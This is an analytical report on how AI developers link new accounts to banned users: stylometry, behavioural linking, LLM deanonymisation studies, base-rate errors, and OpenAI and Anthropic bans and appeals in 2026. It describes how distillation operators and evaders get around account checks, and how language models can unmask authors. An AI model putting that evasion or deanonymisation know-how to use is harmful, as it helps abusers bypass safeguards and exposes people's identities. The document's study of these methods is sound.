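The customers who wrote those requests apparently did not know they were using Claude. Some included sensitive information, and Anthropic found working login details tied to a Russian defence agency. In a case like this, a cluster correctly identifies the business that controls the accounts, but the conversations in it come from many unrelated people. If the developer treated them as the work of one banned user, it would be badly wrong about who wrote what.

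These attributions are Anthropic's own, and Beijing has rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory. If the attributions are right, identifying Moonshot did not keep it out. In February, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million to the company between May and July. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but Moonshot clearly still had access on a very large scale.

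Limits on phone numbers and cards make this kind of operation more expensive. If every account in a network of 20,000 had to pass Anthropic's phone check, the operator would need almost 7,000 numbers. But a proxy service can recover the cost from its customers, and some of these accounts use Claude through cloud platforms, where Anthropic may not run the check itself.

Determined groups also change the signals that developers look for. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a February memo to a US congressional committee, accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection and of using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from. Developers still recognise some returning groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports "recidivism" by an influence operation that was probably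 Russian.

Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing them makes it harder for a banned group to move to another service, but if Anthropic has mistakenly linked an innocent customer to such a group, other services could repeat the mistake.

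## Linking accounts by behaviour and writing style

A banned user can buy a new phone and pay with a different card, but will probably keep writing in the same way and asking about the same things. Developers can use stylometry, which infers who wrote a text from measurable habits of language, and behavioural linking, which relies on patterns of use such as when someone is active, the topics they raise and the order in which they make requests. Developers already have the conversations, so neither method requires them to collect new data. Both methods can expose people who hide their technical traces for ordinary privacy reasons.

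### How stylometry works

A chatbot developer would start with the prompts from a banned account, leaving out the model's answers and, ideally, any text the user had pasted in.

Software then turns the text into numbers called features. The oldest features are the rates of function words such as "the", "of" and "upon", which people use without much thought. Others are counts of short character sequences, which reflect spelling, word endings and punctuation habits, such as a space before a question mark. In *PromptPrint*, a study of chatbot users, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) also measured sentence length, vocabulary variety, and the share of capitals and digits. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) adds features that a language model supplies, such as a description of the writer's tone.

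Learned embeddings are a newer option. A neural network converts each text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. Most of these networks are trained to match texts by meaning, so a match may reflect a shared subject more than a shared author.

The software next computes a similarity score between two texts, or between a new text and the average of all the banned account's texts. A common score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and close to 0 when they have little in common.

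Finally, the developer sets a threshold and treats any score above it as a match. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer unrelated users but misses more returning ones. With short texts, the two groups' scores overlap so much that every threshold produces many errors of one kind or the other.

Early stylometry had easier material than chatbot conversations. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used function words to attribute the disputed *Federalist Papers* to James Madison, but they had long essays and essentially two candidates. By 2012 researchers were working with 100,000 bloggers. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of 335 words for those blog posts, and 45 words for the user's side of a conversation in its main collection of chatbot conversations.

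### Closed lists and open populations

Researchers use stylometry to answer three questions, and good results on one may not carry over to another. In closed-set attribution, the software picks the author from a list known to include them. In verification, it determines whether two texts share an author. In open-set attribution, it searches a list but must also detect when the author is not on it. A developer looking for banned users faces the open-set problem, because nearly all new customers are people it has never banned.

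In *PromptPrint*, Patel and colleagues took 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 people in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Half of the prompts were under about 100 characters. When the author was certain to be among these people, the best system identified the right person 64% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The researchers then added prompts from about 200 people who were not on the list. When they set the threshold to accept 1% of these strangers' prompts, their best verification method recognised only 16.6% of the genuine users' prompts. That share fell to 3.4% at a threshold of 0.1% and 2.3% at 0.01%. The last figure is unreliable because 200 people with 20 prompts each supply only about 4,000 prompts, and 0.01% of 4,000 is less than one prompt.

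Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a developer that tested one prompt from each of a million new accounts would falsely match about 100 people and miss almost every returning user.

### How behavioural linking works

Behavioural linking follows the same steps but uses an activity log instead of text. The developer records when each request arrived, what it was about, which tools the user turned on and what they did next. The developer then summarises the log as features, such as the share of activity in each hour of the day or the most common sequences of requests, and compares them with the features of banned accounts.

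Suppose a fraudster uploads a list of names every weekday morning, asks for a personalised email to each person and then has the emails translated into Dutch. If the service bans the account and a new one starts doing the same things in the same order two days later, the resemblance is suspicious even if no sentence matches. Matching names would be stronger evidence, since few other people would have the same list.

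Much behaviour is far less distinctive. Millions of people share a time zone, and students on the same course may ask for help with the same exercises in the same order. As with devices, a match is weaker evidence when many other people would also match.

### Banned users who returned to Wikipedia

Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, tested these ideas on actual ban evaders. They started with 19,395 groups of Wikipedia accounts, each group traced by moderators to a single user, and merged overlapping groups. Within each group, they paired a banned account with the next account its owner opened. They kept only the first pair from each group so that habitual evaders would not dominate, which left 8,551 pairs.

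The median user came back after just under five days. The new account lasted three and a half days, compared with 18 for the old one, although the user made more edits per day with it.

Many users returned to editing the same pages. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of pages both accounts had edited by the number either had edited. The average was 0.12 for true pairs and 0.0001 for comparison pairs, which matched the banned account with an unrelated malicious one. By the same measure, vocabulary overlap was 0.118 for true pairs and 0.046 for comparison pairs. Page overlap therefore distinguished true pairs much more clearly than vocabulary overlap did.

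In 32% of pairs, the evader's new account outlasted the old one. These users swore less than before and chose less similar usernames, but they were even more likely than other evaders to edit their old pages.

The researchers then trained logistic regression models, which weigh features and produce a probability. The features covered timing, editing history and language, including page overlap, text similarity, and scores for emotional and psychological vocabulary. The researchers left out usernames because people can easily change them.

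| Task | Accounts the model had to tell apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict at the time of a ban whether the user will return | Banned users who came back and banned users who did not | AUC 0.78 |
| Detect a returning user after three edits | Returning users and ordinary newcomers | AUC 0.85 |
| Detect a returning user once someone reports the account | Returning users and other malicious users | AUC 0.90 |
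| Find the returning user's earlier account | The right account and about 50 other recently banned ones | MRR 0.97 |

AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. In the early-detection task, the model therefore scored a returning user higher than an ordinary newcomer about 85% of the time. For predicting who would return, the AUC was 0.72 using editing history alone, 0.56 using language alone, and no better than chance using timing.

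Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how close to the top of a list the model puts the right account. The model scores 1 for ranking it first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and the MRR is the average of these scores. An MRR of 0.97 means the model nearly always ranked the right account first. The right account was in the top five 99% of the time.

These results would look much worse at the scale of a popular chatbot. An AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that flag half of all users, but a developer could use only very strict ones. If the scores of returning users and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 means that catching 20% of returning users would involve wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, or about three million people on a service with 300 million users.

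The ranking task was easier still, because the right account was always on a list of about 50. An MRR of 0.97 implies that each wrong account had roughly a 1 in 800 chance of ranking above the right one, assuming all were equally likely to. At that rate, if the list held a million banned accounts, more than 1,200 wrong ones would rank above the right one. The model would also rank some banned account first for every new customer, including those who had no earlier account.

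The data probably also make the method look better than it is, because they include only evaders whom moderators caught and banned again. Moderators may have noticed some of these evaders because they returned to the same pages. Niverthi and colleagues warn against penalising anyone purely on suspicion of ban evasion. They recommend using such tools only in egregious cases, to support human moderators.

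Some chatbot users keep asking about the same software project, set of files or person, much as Wikipedia editors return to the same pages. For these users, the Wikipedia results suggest that a developer would learn more from these recurring subjects than from their writing style. People who ask unrelated everyday questions leave much less to compare.

### Matching accounts with language models

Classical stylometry is designed to ignore the subject of a text, because two strangers can share an interest. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) instead used everything people revealed about themselves in ordinary posts.

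The method has four steps. First, a language model reads an account's posts and summarises identifying details such as job, interests and habits. The system then uses embeddings to find the accounts with the most similar summaries. Next, a language model compares the best candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold.

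In their test most like ban evasion, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two parts, a year apart. The system tried to match 5,000 earlier histories to a pool of 10,000 later ones. At 99% precision (the share of its matches that were right), its recall (the share of findable users it matched correctly) was about a third. An older method, which compared only the forums people had posted in, found almost nobody.

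The system did even better at matching 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, although the pool held about 89,000 candidates. Its recall was 45% at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for the older method. These users had publicly linked their two profiles before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably less guarded than people with something to hide.

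In a third test, the researchers matched people's posts in a general film forum with their posts in specialist ones, using only their opinions of films. Recall fell to 2.8% at 99% precision, in a pool of 9,781. Recall rose with the number of films a person had mentioned in both places. At 90% precision, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned one and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

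All of these figures assume that everyone the system searches for is in the pool. For a developer checking new accounts, hardly anyone would be. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this situation:

Precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of searches that have a true match, and *T* is recall. *M* is the rate at which the system picks the wrong person when a true match exists, and *F* is the rate at which it picks someone when no match exists. As π shrinks, *F* soon dominates the result.

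The researchers estimated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a simpler version of the system could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision, which would potentially be useful against banned users. But the experiment was too small to show whether precision would stay that high when matches are so rare, which is the most important question for ban enforcement. According to the formula, 90% precision would require *F* to be about one in a million, and the researchers tested only 5,000 people who had no match. Even if the system made no errors on those 5,000, the true value of *F* could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%.

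Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, search a large pool in another way, by dividing tens of thousands of texts into small groups. A language model picks the most likely match from each group, and the winners advance to further rounds. Like the ranking in the Wikipedia study, this produces a best candidate, but the developer still has to decide whether the match is good enough.

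### From a pseudonym to a name

Language models can also identify the person behind an account. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web search summaries of 338 Hacker News users, with direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

They also tried it on interviews in which scientists had told an AI interviewer how they used AI in their research. Anthropic had published these interviews after removing some personal details. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past work, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers judged this by hand because they had no list of the participants. Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had already identified six of 24.

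The newest models can sometimes identify a text's author from memory. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

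These results depend on the model's training data including other writing by the same person. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with no recent activity there. In a repeated test, it almost never identified anyone whose username it had not learned.

A banned user who has never published anything is therefore fairly safe from this kind of recognition. The people most exposed are prolific writers, including many journalists, academics and campaigners, who may have good reasons to use a chatbot under a pseudonym. A developer does not need to know their names to enforce a ban, but its model may be able to identify them.

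### What carries over to chatbot prompts

Prompts differ from forum posts in ways that mostly make linking harder, since they are short and people adapt them to the task. Patel and colleagues found that a user's sentence length, punctuation and similar habits differed from other people's on average but varied a lot from one prompt to the next. They picked the right author 25% of the time using only these habits, compared with 63% using vocabulary. More text helps, as their vocabulary method's accuracy with 1,034 candidates rose from 39% with five sample prompts per user to 57% with ten.

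Pham and colleagues came closest to testing what a developer would need to do when a banned user returns under a new name. They imagined users with a known history switching to a service that hides their identity from the developer, which puts the developer in much the same position. They sorted real conversations by date, treated the last quarter as anonymous, and tried to trace each of those to a user from the earlier period, without assuming that its author had appeared then.

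The researchers used WildChat, a collection of general conversations, and SWE-Chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and AI coding agents. After cleaning, WildChat had about 172,500 conversations from 25,000 users, while SWE-Chat had 146 users. The researchers set the threshold so that they would wrongly match 10% of people with no known history. Among users with a known history, they correctly traced at least one conversation for 50–75% in SWE-Chat but only about 10% in WildChat.

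A 10% error rate is far too high for enforcement. Among a million new customers, the developer would wrongly match 100,000 to someone else. The SWE-Chat result is more impressive as a way of choosing cases for closer inspection, but it rests on only about 30 returning users. The result may also partly reflect their projects. The researchers removed file paths, web addresses and repository names, but someone who works on the same program for months will still describe the same functions and bugs. A colleague working on that program will describe them too, so a developer that treated the project as a sign of identity might confuse the two people.

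Recent history worked better than old history, so a developer has the best chance of recognising a returning user soon after the ban. More history did not necessarily help, because it also added more people with whom the user could be confused.

Researchers also remove material that a developer would have to deal with. Pham and colleagues discarded conversations from different users that began or ended with the same 50 characters. Most of these conversations came from bots. Real customers also paste in contracts, homework questions and prompts they found online, so a crude system might mistake two strangers who submit the same long passage for one person.

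AI-written text causes a similar problem. Desai and colleagues found that the models named the right reviewer for only 1–4% of the journal reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated. People who draft their prompts with another chatbot may leave equally little of their own style in them. This would hide some banned users and could make many innocent people look alike.

The language a user writes in can be very weak or quite strong evidence of who they are. Writing in English reveals almost nothing, while writing in Icelandic narrows the field considerably. An Icelandic speaker is therefore easier to recognise, but also easier to mistake for another Icelandic speaker whom the developer has banned. *PromptPrint* covered only English, as did Pham and colleagues' tests on SWE-Chat, where other languages were so rare that a match would have been trivial.

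People confide in chatbots, which makes their accounts easier to link. Over several conversations, someone might mention a rare illness, a divorce and a job at a small firm, details that could identify them only in combination. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested whether such clues could identify people in anonymised ChatGPT logs. A language model picked out 30 revealing conversations from 1,916 sessions, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. They describe one confirmed case in which an agent with web access identified the user from the remaining clues. This shows that deleting names is not enough to protect everyone, but one success among the most revealing conversations does not show that most users are identifiable.

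### Disguising style

Banned users can try to change their writing style themselves or with software, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Patel and colleagues found that replacing adjectives and adverbs with synonyms had almost no effect, while fully paraphrasing every prompt cut their success rate from 64% to 43%. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting tools barely reduced the number of users they could trace.

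The two results are compatible. Patel and colleagues tested prompts one at a time and relied heavily on wording, which paraphrasing changes. Pham and colleagues used embeddings that also capture the subject, and they counted a user as traced if even one conversation identified them. A banned user who keeps discussing the same unusual subject would have to disguise the subject too, which may defeat the purpose of returning.

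If a developer relied on a language model to judge writing style, someone might be able to make an innocent person look like the owner of an abusive account by imitating that person's writing. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users and then to identify the author of the imitations. Among 166 users whom the model was very familiar with and could recognise from real comments, it named the imitated user in 45% of cases. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), however, reports that prompting a language model to copy another person's style did not fool the methods researchers use to check authorship.

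### Adding style to the odds

Writing style is most useful when other evidence has already narrowed the search. In the example from the previous section, a new account matched a banned one on both device and network, which brought the odds of a shared owner to 0.15, or a probability of 13%. Suppose the developer then compares the writing and gets a score that 20% of returning users would reach, but only 1% of other people. That score multiplies the odds by 20, to 3, or a probability of 75%.

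At 75%, one match in four would still be wrong, so the pair still belongs with a human reviewer.

A score below the threshold would have lowered the probability only from 13% to about 11%, because 80% of returning users would score below it too, so a developer could not use a low score to clear someone.

Without other evidence, the same score would be almost useless. If the odds of a match start at 1 in 10 million, multiplying them by 20 raises them only to 1 in 500,000. A developer that searched its whole user base by style would find a great many people who happen to write like someone it had banned.

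Writing style might help distinguish a banned user from a relative who shares the same computer, since a brother and sister may write quite differently. After allowing for the shared household, the device and network matches gave a probability of only about 0.3% that the new account belonged to the banned user. A style match would raise that to about 6%, so the developer would still be very likely to have found a relative. Even 6% may be too high, because people who live or work together often share a language, a dialect and some interests, so more than 1% of relatives might reach the same score. The developer would need to measure how often people in the same household match.

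The AI service would also have to keep something from the banned account for comparison. Storing a short description of the person's style would be less intrusive than storing their conversations, but would probably work less well. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), language models picked the right author from a list up to 43% of the time using writing samples, and up to 33% using only descriptions. The researchers based each description on a single sample, so fuller descriptions might narrow the gap.

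### What developers have disclosed

Developers have said very little about how they use behaviour to find returning users. OpenAI has not publicly explained which signals its system uses to identify repeat violators, and the behavioural analysis it mentioned in April could cover only patterns within one account.

There is better evidence of behavioural linking against organised groups. For example, coordinated traffic helped Anthropic trace the distillation campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banned accounts by what their users were doing, including planning surveillance and researching critics of the Chinese government, and OpenAI says these users were "apparently linked" to government entities. A shared purpose evidently helps investigators understand such accounts, but this does not show that software compared their users' writing styles.

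No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has used stylometry to catch a returning banned user. They may have decided that it makes too many mistakes, or they may use it without disclosing it so that evaders do not adapt.

The technology would not be hard for AI developers to build. Pham and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, already combines summaries written by a language model with embeddings. Lermen and colleagues' method begins with the same two steps, so a developer that can group conversations by subject already has much of what it would need to link those written by the same person. Anthropic designed Clio to find broad patterns across many users while protecting their privacy, and nothing suggests that it uses Clio to link accounts.

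## False matches and appeals

Any method of linking accounts will produce some false matches. The number depends partly on the detector's error rate and partly on the base rate, which is the share of examined accounts that belong to returning banned users. That share is probably small among new customers, so even an accurate detector can flag more innocent people than returning banned users.

### The base-rate problem

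Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 new accounts belong to banned users, and a detector flags 90% of those accounts and 0.5% of the rest. It flags 900 accounts correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so only about 15% of the 5,895 flagged accounts belong to banned users.

A company could truthfully call this detector 99.5% accurate, because it classifies all but 5,095 of the million accounts correctly. By the same measure, a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate. For someone whose account the developer has just closed, the relevant figure is the 15% of flagged accounts that belong to returning banned users.

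The same detector performs very differently at other base rates:

| Banned users among a million new accounts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | about 5,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 4,500 | 95% |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its base rate. The rate could be fairly high on a service where resellers constantly replace lost accounts, but a high average would mislead the developer about ordinary customers. Nearly all flags on accounts opened in bulk might be right even if most flags on accounts opened from family laptops are wrong, so a developer would need to measure the two groups separately.

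For 90% of its flags to be correct while still catching 900 banned users, the developer could wrongly flag only 100 of the 999,000 innocent accounts. That is a false-flag rate of about 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the earlier rate.

The developer could reach 90% precision by raising the threshold alone, but it would miss many more banned users. If the scores of banned users and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, the stricter threshold would catch only about 500 of the 1,000 banned users and wrongly flag about 55 other people. Compared with the lower threshold, it would spare more than 4,900 innocent people but miss another 400 banned ones. The developer needs better evidence to reduce both kinds of error.

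### Human review and milder responses

A developer can also have staff check each flag before closing an account. At ten minutes each, 5,895 flags would take about 980 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. If the reviewers clear 95% of the wrongly flagged accounts and confirm 90% of the correct flags, the developer closes 810 accounts correctly and about 250 wrongly, so almost one closure in four is still a mistake. To reduce that to one in ten, the reviewers would have to clear about 98% of the wrong flags.

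They are unlikely to manage this if they see only the signals that produced the flag. If a brother and sister share a laptop, for example, a reviewer has no more evidence than the software had that they are two people. Reading the conversations would help, because one account might plainly belong to a schoolchild and the other to an accountant. But staff would then read the private conversations of thousands of people, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

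Whether to act on an uncertain match also depends on what the developer does to the account. Closing every flagged account without review shuts out about 5.5 innocent people for each banned user. This makes sense only if letting in one banned user does more harm than 5.5 wrongful closures, which may well be true for someone who planned a shooting but almost certainly isn't for someone who missed a deadline to verify their age.

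Instead of closing a matched account, the developer could ask for another phone check, switch off the riskiest features for a few days, or monitor the account more closely. If a short restriction does a twentieth as much harm as a closure, restricting all 4,995 innocent users does about as much harm as closing 250 of their accounts. Restrictions do less to stop a determined banned user, and closer monitoring intrudes on the privacy of people who may never learn of it. Still, for a match that is probably wrong, a reversible response seems clearly better than a permanent ban.

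One wrongful ban can also lead to another. When a developer bans an innocent person, it may add that person's phone number, card and laptop to the records it checks new accounts against. A relative who signs up on the same laptop could then be matched to a banned user who never broke a rule.

### The November 2026 closures

In early November 2026, many ChatGPT users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. One of them, a subscriber to the $200-a-month Pro plan, wrote on Reddit on 7 November that OpenAI had cited a suspected link to an account it had closed earlier. The user denied having owned or used any other account and appealed. About an hour later, OpenAI replied that the ban would stand, according to *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技.

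VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) quotes a forum user who described even faster rejections. The user, who had paid for ChatGPT for about four years, said OpenAI rejected a first appeal within minutes and a second, more detailed one in about a minute, "too fast for anyone to have read it". Later messages to support brought instant replies referring back to the closed appeal.

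*突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, says that quite a few people who described their use as ordinary lost accounts over supposed links to banned ones. Based on user reports, it says that an automated system chose the accounts in bulk and that people who shared payment cards or devices were among the worst affected. Linking accounts through shared cards and devices would be expected to produce this pattern, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it did this.

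The users' reports also suggest other explanations. 机器之心 lists people who had resold API credits, shared team subscriptions or bought subscriptions in low-price countries. Some people said they had done none of this, and one had supposedly used only the free version to read academic papers. Other users had several accounts of their own and kept them all.

A different Pro user suspected that connecting through VPN servers in several regions had caused the ban. OpenAI's support account replied that it could not handle appeals on a public forum because they involved account details, and pointed the user to the link in the ban email and the official appeal form. It gave no reason for the ban. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) noted on 8 November that OpenAI had not issued an announcement about the closures or said how many accounts it had closed. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the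 closures since.

These are users' own accounts, and some may be untrue. The Reddit user might have been hiding an earlier account, might have forgotten one, or might share a computer with someone OpenAI had banned. 凤凰网科技 cautions that the cases may not all come from one enforcement action and that nobody has established which bans were mistaken. The Reddit complaint is still useful because it specifically reports that OpenAI gave a link to another account as the reason for a ban. OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts does not list such a link among its reasons, although "circumventing security or access restrictions" might cover it.

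### Suspensions that OpenAI reversed

The evidence of wrongful suspensions on 5 June 2026 is firmer, because OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It did not say what the issue was or how many accounts it affected. Nothing suggests that account linking caused the issue, so the episode is evidence of how OpenAI corrects its mistakes, but not of how often it links the wrong people.

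OpenAI resolved this incident quickly. It began investigating at 13:26 UTC and declared the affected services recovered at 16:09, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Users regained access and received an email about their account. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), another copy of the status updates, shows that OpenAI first described the suspensions as incorrect at 15:19, almost two hours into its investigation.

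Anyone who appealed before then was asking OpenAI to review a decision it did not yet know was faulty. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Madbaron (2026) described appealing immediately and receiving an automatic rejection. Madbaron said that people who had waited got their accounts back, while those who had already lost an appeal stayed banned. Support staff replied that OpenAI had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually, which would mean the fault did not cause Madbaron's ban.

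But the staff also confirmed the rule Madbaron was complaining about. Once OpenAI issues a final decision on an appeal, support cannot override it or start a second review. This rule could keep someone banned if their appeal failed because OpenAI had not yet found its error.

That may have happened to rvarella, who reported in *Account Deactivated* that they received a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection. Support suggested appealing again, but rvarella said the system would not allow it. Support then said that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and left the outcome unchanged, and that it could provide no more information. The ban may have been a separate one that fell on the same day by chance, but rvarella could not determine this from what OpenAI told them.

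In another thread titled *Account Deactivated*, a user said OpenAI had answered their appeal, admitted the mistake and promised to restore the account, but never did. VPNLab.io mentions a subscriber banned in a further wave at the end of June who got their account back with an apology, but on the free plan instead of their paid one.

On 23 October, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who posts as log4j, citing "Cyber Abuse". Two days earlier, the researcher had published an analysis of the software on their own Samsung television. They also lost access to a balance of about $500. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that the case caused an outcry among programmers, and that an OpenAI researcher known as roon said such blocks were mostly accidental because the boundary was hard to draw. On 3 November, 11 days after closing the account, OpenAI apologised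 for having "incorrectly deactivated" it and restored it.

The publicity may have helped log4j. In June, rvarella had complained of not having thousands of followers "to make noise". Log4j also had an advantage over a wrongly linked user, because the dispute concerned log4j's own actions and the public analysis of the television supported their explanation.

### What appeal statistics measure

Anthropic publishes how many bans it reverses on appeal, but these figures may not show how often it bans the wrong people. Its most recent figures, published in July 2026, are much higher than before, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in six months. The table compares them with its figures for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025.

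| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

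Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of users. The published totals are not detailed enough to tell these explanations apart.

Neither percentage measures how often Anthropic bans users wrongly, and estimating the number of wrongful bans in early 2026 requires unreliable assumptions. If the only wrongful bans were those Anthropic reversed, there were 42,000. If the users who appealed were typical of everyone banned, and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, there were about 1.2 million.

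Wrongful bans may be more common among appeals than among bans in general, because someone who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal, while a reseller with thousands of accounts may just replace the ones it loses. But an innocent person may never see the ban email, may not think the account is worth the trouble, or may open a new one instead. Guilty people also appeal, since they have almost nothing to lose.

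The developer also decides appeals against its own bans. If its staff consult the same misleading device match when they review an appeal, they will uphold the wrongful ban, and it will count as correct. They may also reverse a justified ban to give someone a second chance. Appeal statistics may omit corrections that users did not have to request, like those OpenAI made in June, and may include reversals of bans from an earlier period.

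The two rates can be far apart. If the developer closed all 5,895 accounts flagged by the detector described above, and people appealed and won at Anthropic's rates for early 2026, about 206 would appeal and 22 would succeed. The developer could then report that it had reversed fewer than 0.4% of its bans, even though 85% of those bans were wrong. There is no sign that Anthropic's bans are wrong nearly this often, but one could not rule that out from its appeal figures.

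A random audit would give a better estimate of the error rate. If people who had not seen the original decisions examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 100 to be wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 8% and 12%. But when a ban was based on a link to another account, the auditors would often be unable to tell who owned that account. To partly solve this problem, the developer could recruit volunteers who live together and have never broken its rules, mark some of their accounts as banned in a test, and count how often its system matches the other accounts to the marked ones.

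Anthropic's figures do not separate bans based on links from other bans. They therefore say almost nothing about false matches.

### Why a false match is hard to rebut

A user accused of writing something harmful can point to the conversation and explain it, but a user wrongly matched to a banned account has to prove that the account isn't theirs. Showing that they have used their own account harmlessly doesn't prove this, because a returning banned user may also behave well for a while.

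Denying the link does little to help an innocent user, since a returning user would deny it too. Suppose every innocent user denies owning the other account, and so do nine in ten returning users. In the example, a denial would then lower the probability that a flag was right from about 15% to 14%. A reviewer who has heard the same denial from hundreds of evaders may give it even less weight.

Specific facts could make an appeal much more persuasive. If the match is based on a phone number, a bill showing that the user acquired it last month could settle the matter. If it is based on a laptop, the user could explain that they bought it second-hand. But users need to know what the match was based on to know which facts are relevant. Someone who is told nothing might write at length about their work, payment history and good character without thinking to mention that their laptop was second-hand.

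OpenAI's notices can be very vague. A December 2025 notice that a user posted in *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025) mentioned "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies" without naming a rule or any evidence. rvarella asked how to disprove an accusation they did not understand. Some users try to obtain the evidence through data protection law, which in some places gives people a right to reasons. In *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, nextfav reported filing a request under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to learn why OpenAI had imposed a ban. In *Enforcement ban*, a user of the gaming platform Roblox said they had requested the records behind an "account-association" decision and were still seeking a manual review.

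Developers have a good reason to keep their detection methods secret. A returning user who learns that a payment card identified them will change the card. Publishing exact rules would also help resellers test how many accounts they can open before the system reacts. An innocent person needs much the same information to appeal a ban as a skilled evader needs to get around one, and the developer cannot reliably tell them apart. This justifies withholding some details, but hardly all of them.

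### Remedies for wrongly linked users

A developer could tell the user which account it thinks they own without revealing which signals matched. For example, it could show the first letter and domain of the account's email address and the month the account was opened. A user who recognises the account as belonging to their son, a former flatmate or their employer could then explain the connection.

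This would give most evaders little help, because they already know which accounts they have lost. Someone who runs many accounts would learn more. If the matched account was the only one of their old accounts that had used a certain card, they could guess that the card had exposed them. Masking also does not fully protect the other account's owner, since a parent may recognise a child's address from a single letter. The developer should therefore not say why it banned that account. For large clusters of accounts run by organised groups, it might reasonably disclose nothing.

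*Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* quotes OpenAI's support staff telling onect that each appeal "requires a thorough review by the team". That is hard to reconcile with the one-minute rejection a user described in November, unless OpenAI had changed its process or staff had already examined the case.

A reviewer can improve on the automated decision only if they consider something new, such as the user's explanation or the contents of both accounts. They also need the power to reverse the ban, which OpenAI's forum staff lack once a decision is final. When a developer discovers a fault like the one in June, it should automatically reopen every appeal it rejected while the fault was active. This would take little effort and not depend on users knowing about the fault.

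An independent reviewer outside the company could examine the secret evidence and judge whether it supports the link to a banned user, without revealing it to the person appealing. The reviewer would also have less reason to defend the original decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages on bans describe no such review.

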